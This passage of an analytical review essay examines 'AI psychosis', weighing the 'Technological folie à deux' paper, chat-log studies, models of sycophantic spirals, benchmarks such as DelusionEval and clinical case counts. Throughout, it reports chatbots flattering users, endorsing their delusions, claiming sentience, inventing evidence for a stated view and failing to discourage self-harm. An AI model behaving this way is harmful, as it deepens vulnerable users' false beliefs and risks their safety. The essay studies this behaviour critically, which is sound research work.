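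Allan Brooks may also be a borderline case. He kept looking for contrary evidence and dropped his belief when he got it, so he looks more like a badly misinformed man than a deluded one, at least at the end. Nielsen and Osler would caution against relying too heavily on the usual definition of a delusion, which they consider flawed.

Torous and his co-authors, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux, propose replacing the single label with four roles. Augustin and colleagues had borrowed two of them, the catalyst and the amplifier. The third is the "co-author", which Torous told the Harvard Gazette is a chatbot that encourages risky action through a story that develops over time. His example is the case behind the BBC story, in which a young man broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had supported his claim to be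 an assassin. In the fourth role, the "object", the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

The distinction could affect treatment. Torous imagines someone who is developing schizophrenia and begins to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness. He contrasts this person with a patient who has been managing an established illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and away from other people. In the second case, the chatbot is an amplifier, and cutting back on it might help a good deal.

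These roles can overlap, and the catalyst role is hard to assign because a doctor has to judge that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot, which nobody can observe in a single case. Torous admits that this is very hard to prove, especially from media reports. He still thinks it is the right question, and he worries that the loose label obscures the few people who might have stayed well without a chatbot.

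His complaint is convincing against "AI psychosis" as a diagnosis, but less so against its use as a rough search label, which has helped doctors and journalists find cases they can then sort more carefully. It also does not count against the feedback loop, which could operate whether the chatbot is a catalyst, an amplifier or a co-author.

Nielsen and Osler also take the worry seriously. They propose that long conversations with a chatbot can cause "existential drift", a gradual change in a person's background sense of what is real and shared with others. Because the chatbot answers as another person would, the user still feels part of a shared world while moving into a private one. This can happen without psychosis, or even a delusion. If they are right, a method that scores the paranoia in each message, as Dohnány and colleagues' did, could miss the early stages. But a change in someone's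 sense of reality is harder to measure than a stated belief, so their proposal will be harder to test.

### From a simulated user to a person

Folie à deux requires two believers, and a chatbot may not believe anything. Halassa says that these systems "simply generate text conditioned on prior input", and Dohnány and colleagues don't strongly claim otherwise. This matters little for the feedback loop, which only requires the user to mistake the chatbot's reply for independent agreement.

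Alexander notes that in folie à deux, separating the two people usually cures the one who took on the other's delusion. He thinks the division into a first and a second sufferer doesn't apply to a user and a chatbot, because the idea probably came from the user.

The comparison with folie à deux may still be useful. Alexander would expect the companion to have fewer hallucinations and less disorganised speech than the first sufferer, because the companion picked up the belief in a fairly normal way. The King's College cases follow a similar pattern, though Alexander does not make that connection himself. They are weak support because they came from news reports, and a journalist may easily miss or leave out a symptom.

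A more serious problem with the simulation is that GPT-4o-mini played the user, the chatbot and the judge. Dohnány and colleagues saw signs of human biases in the simulated user's messages, but a language model playing a user also adapts to whatever is already in the conversation, as the chatbot does. The simulated user may have become more paranoid for that reason alone, in which case the simulation did not test the half of the loop that depends on human psychology.

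Using the same model as judge could also have inflated the result. If GPT-4o-mini tends to rate certain phrases as paranoid, and two copies of it in conversation tend to pick up each other's phrases, shared wording would look like spreading paranoia. The researchers also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so high scores in those conversations cannot show how often an ordinary chatbot would. These possible problems are inferred from the design and may turn out to be harmless. Dohnány and colleagues published their code, so anyone can repeat the runs with a different judge or with human raters.

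Diel and colleagues make a broader criticism of studies that send invented prompts to chatbots. Such studies usually start a new chat with no history, whereas real users often have months of earlier conversations and personal settings. Real users may also notice a bad reply and ignore it. Dohnány and colleagues used the chatbot's personas to stand in for the missing history, but they had no way to account for users who dismiss a bad reply and leave the chat.

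The best defence of "Technological folie à deux" is that it simulated only the user's side of the conversation. The chatbot was a real chatbot model, so its tendency to follow the user's paranoia is direct evidence about that model, at least under those instructions. For the human side, the paper cites earlier findings that people's judgements shift after they interact with biased AI systems of other kinds, and that the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies affects users' reported mood. Both findings involved real people, but a change in judgement or mood is much less severe than a delusion.

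Several of the paper's caveats were there from the start. The one about simulated users was not.

| Point | Preprint, July 2025 | Journal version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Causality is difficult to infer from the anecdotal reports | Stated | Stated |
| Many aspects of the proposal are "speculative" | Stated | Stated |
| Nobody knows how common belief amplification is | Stated | Stated |
| A chatbot's "beliefs" are shorthand | Stated | Stated |
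| Simulated users can reveal little about human thinking | Not stated | Stated |
| How the loop relates to folie à deux | It ultimately results in a technological one | In the extreme, it "resembles" one |
| People with mental health conditions, in the abstract | They "face increased risks" | They "may face increased risks" |

The added caveat answers the most damaging criticism of the simulation. Peer review may have prompted it, or the authors may have thought of it themselves. There is no good reason to credit the public critics with the change.

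The journal version of "Technological folie à deux" is less cautious than the preprint in how it describes the news reports. The preprint introduces them as cases "pointing to emergence of severe mental health crises". The journal version makes a stronger claim about cause, that harmful patterns of thought in those reports "appear to have been driven by chatbot use", but cites the same three news stories and Reddit thread.

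## What later studies found on the disputed points

Dohnány and colleagues ended their paper by calling for researchers to test belief amplification, particularly over long periods of use, and to find out how common it was. They also asked companies to share safety data with researchers and regulators. Under their yellow-card proposal, users, teachers and therapists would report new cases.

In August 2025, Søren Østergaard similarly called for systematic study of his 2023 hypothesis about chatbots and delusions, which predated most of the public cases. Meanwhile, a support group, the Human Line Project, was collecting cases informally. It had documented almost 300 by the time of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026).

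### Do users and chatbots influence each other?

The best evidence so far comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many of the messages were collected through the Human Line Project. Where the chatbot could be identified, it was usually GPT-4o. A language model labeled every message, and in a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78% of the time.

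The users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages. Conversations tended to last more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Moore and colleagues cite Dohnány and colleagues on feedback loops, but it is impossible to tell from Moore and colleagues' counts whether the users were leading the chatbots or the other way around.

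Most of the same team took up that question in a follow-up, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026). They set out to test Dohnány and colleagues' mechanism against a simpler explanation, that the chatbot only echoes a user who would have become just as deluded without it. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then modelled the odds that later messages would endorse one. In the model, a delusional message raises the odds of further delusional messages from both its sender and the other party. Each increase fades at a steady rate, and new increases add to whatever remains of earlier ones.

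| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Average build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. Users had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost at once. The chatbot's effect on users started out weaker but was the larger of the two after about two turns. The model fitted the logs significantly worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

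This supports the two-way loop and matches the original simulation, in which the user also had the stronger immediate effect. But the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Dohnány and colleagues had put more weight on sycophancy, and Augustin and colleagues, in their account of an "amplification spiral", suspect that sycophancy matters most. Mehta and colleagues think a chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies did more than sycophancy to sustain these delusions. That could help explain why Allan Brooks got a different answer from Gemini.

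The result does not prove that chatbots changed what users believed. Mehta and colleagues rely on timing. If a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's next ones, beyond what the user's own history predicts, influence is a reasonable explanation. But something else, such as a user's worsening mania, could be driving both. The labels may also exaggerate the link, although the researchers do not raise this. The labelling model had the three preceding messages as context, so it may have been more likely to label a user's ambiguous message delusional when it followed a delusional reply. All 19 people had volunteered for research on chatbot harm, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how often other users resist the same replies.

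Chandra and colleagues, who cite Dohnány and colleagues among those who had described the feedback loop in words, used mathematics to test whether it could trap someone who reasons perfectly. Their imaginary user is deciding between two possibilities, such as vaccines being safe or dangerous, and starts out at 50% for each. In every round she states one of the two as her opinion, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.

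The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With the numbers Chandra and colleagues chose, each report for the false belief multiplies its odds by 1.5. Twelve more reports for it than against it would take her from 50% to just over 99%, the level they count as a catastrophic spiral. A few early reports for one side make her more likely to voice that view, and a sycophantic chatbot then gives her more evidence for it.

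The study simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and happened about half the time with one that was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still select which true statements to include.

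This first user is rational but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows the chatbot may be flattering her and tries to work out how much. This second user spiralled far less often, in under 2% of conversations. Her risk was highest at moderate levels of sycophancy, because constant flattery was easy for her to detect.

Dohnány and colleagues argued that the danger requires human bias as well as sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues challenge this claim, because the user in their model has no confirmation bias and still spirals. The model shows only that this is possible in principle. Its user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, and the model cannot show how often real people spiral.

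Other researchers have tested only the chatbot's half of the loop. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues put eight models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. They scored each relevant reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for amplifying it. The average was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 1.34. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested that the user seek help. Models did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or at a harmful plan, which is probably closer to how many real conversations go. As with Tim Hua's simulated users, a bad reply could not make the user any worse.

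The most useful test of newer models is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026), which also cites Dohnány and colleagues on feedback loops. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 real users, gave each model the conversation up to a given user message, and scored its reply. In the original logs, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies in the relevant stretches showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient. GPT-5.4 showed such behaviour in 15.6% of its replies.

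That comparison overstates the newer model's improvement, because the team had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, its rate was 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer measure of progress and is still large. Among other companies' models, which varied widely, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and a version of Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. Companies have since released newer models that the test does not cover.

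Longer conversations made some of this behaviour worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. Dohnány and colleagues had warned that short tests would miss this kind of change.

Even good scores may not carry over to the products people use. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between those results and results from the ordinary chat window. In the chat window, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o. Another study, summarised in JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, found high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies in all three versions of ChatGPT it tested, though GPT-5 did better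 than the free version.

An experiment with real users would settle whether the chatbot's replies change what people believe. Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to deliberately draw people into delusions. Researchers could instead try to reduce the chatbot's influence by randomly giving some consenting heavy users a version that questions unusual beliefs or regularly restarts without its earlier replies. If those users became less convinced of their false beliefs than users of the ordinary version, the chatbot's replies must have been helping to sustain them. If a large trial found no difference, the echo explanation would be much more plausible.

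### How common is it?

The largest clinical count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. John Torous had waited for such an increase in Boston, but it never came. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the Vanderbilt centre's records for terms such as "ChatGPT", according to their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. JAMA Psychiatry published the study on 7 October 2026.

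The records covered 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the researchers classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having AI psychosis, which they defined as psychosis linked with chatbot use. Of those 28, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, before any established diagnosis.

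Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and only 29% of them were in a first episode. These cases support Nielsen and Osler's point that doctors can learn little from the subject of a delusion, since a person can believe that an AI is controlling them without ever having talked to one.

The true number at Vanderbilt is probably higher than 28, since a search of records can find only what clinicians wrote down. The researchers also used a clinically unvalidated rating system, and all the patients came from one centre. They note that 24 of the 28 cases (86%) appeared after the release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024, though that period made up only about 57% of the study. The timing fits the sycophancy explanation, but chatbots were also gaining users and clinicians were hearing more about the problem, so the count would probably have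 risen anyway.

A Danish team, Olsen and colleagues, also searched psychiatric case notes. According to a summary by Moore and colleagues, the team found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. That count includes harms other than psychosis.

In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 490,000 of the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues mention.

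| Source | Who was counted | What counted as a case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Patients in mental health care over about 40 months | Psychosis that researchers linked to chatbot use | 28 of 215,712 (0.013%) |
| Olsen and colleagues | Psychiatric patients in Denmark | Possible harm to mental health from a chatbot | 38 patients |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users in one week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in conversations | 0.07% |
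| Human Line Project | People who came forward or whom others reported | Delusional spirals or "AI psychosis" | Almost 300 cases |

OpenAI and Vanderbilt measured different things, which helps explain why OpenAI's percentage is more than five times Vanderbilt's, even though psychiatric patients should be at greater risk than the general public. OpenAI looked for signs of illness, whatever the cause. It could count someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and asks ChatGPT about a hidden message in a bus timetable, even if the reply is sensible and does no harm. Psychosis is common enough that a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell in any given week. Vanderbilt's researchers counted only patients at one medical centre whose notes mentioned a chatbot, and only when they judged from the notes that it was involved.

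Vanderbilt's figure works out to about one patient in 7,700, which is probably close to Scott Alexander's broader estimate of one person in 10,000 only by coincidence. Alexander's estimate is a yearly rate for the general population, while Vanderbilt's figure covers more than three years of people already in care.

A yellow-card scheme could reveal a new kind of harm quickly, but it would not settle the matter either, because reports depend on who has heard of the scheme and chooses to use it. To measure how often psychosis occurs among chatbot users, clinics in several regions would have to ask every new patient with psychosis the same questions about chatbot use, and researchers would need to know how many people in those regions use chatbots and how heavily. They could then compare the rate of new psychosis in heavy users with the rate in similar people who rarely use chatbots.

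### Does the chatbot start the illness?

The Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 patients and was the object of the delusion in 21%. Torous and his co-authors had proposed both roles. That leaves about four patients for all the other roles, so the chatbot apparently was not the catalyst in most cases.

Patients in a first episode may have had symptoms before any chatbot use, so the high share of first episodes does not show that chatbots started the illness. Given the group sizes, at least seven of the 28 patients were both in a first episode and in the amplifier group. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. On her account, people turn to the chatbot because they are ill, and it may then make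 the illness worse. This is compatible with Dohnány and colleagues' loop, though it gives the chatbot a smaller role in how the illness begins.

Some cases are harder to explain this way. Pierre and colleagues' patient with no earlier psychosis was a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother. López González adds, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, that the woman had worked on large language models. She hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, and it told her that she was "at the edge of something". Her expertise did not protect her, which is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' finding that a user who knows about sycophancy can still spiral into delusion. In 2026, Østergaard reported another case, of a man with no psychiatric history.

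These cases make it plausible that a chatbot can help bring on psychosis in someone with no earlier diagnosis. But stimulants and lack of sleep may have contributed in the woman's case, and many people who develop psychosis have no earlier diagnosis.

Mehta and colleagues suggest a possibility in between. Many people have mildly delusional ideas that never become an illness. Clinicians are more concerned when a person thinks about the idea constantly, is certain of it and suffers because of it. A chatbot that keeps returning to the idea could increase the preoccupation and the certainty. The person might then have stayed well without the chatbot, even though it supplied neither the original belief nor the vulnerability. This seems the most plausible reading of the present evidence, but the logs do not establish it. The labels record what users wrote rather than how certain or distressed they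 were, and Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes for the 19 users.

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, are working with Stanford and hope to learn more from chat logs. Logs matched with medical records could show whether a patient's sleep, mood or beliefs had changed before the chatbot began to agree with the patient. That would expose some mistaken claims that a chatbot caused a delusion, for example when the delusion was already fully formed in the patient's first message.

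Even with a perfect timeline, researchers would need a comparison group. They could follow people with no history of psychosis, record their sleep, drug use and family history at the start, and see whether heavy chatbot users become ill more often than similar people who use chatbots little. A company could provide stronger evidence by introducing a less sycophantic model to randomly chosen users first. If fewer of them had a first episode than other users, sycophancy would be a cause of some new illness. If first episodes were equally common but milder or shorter, the chatbot would look more like an amplifier than a cause. Either study would need access to health records and, because first episodes are rare, a very large number of users.
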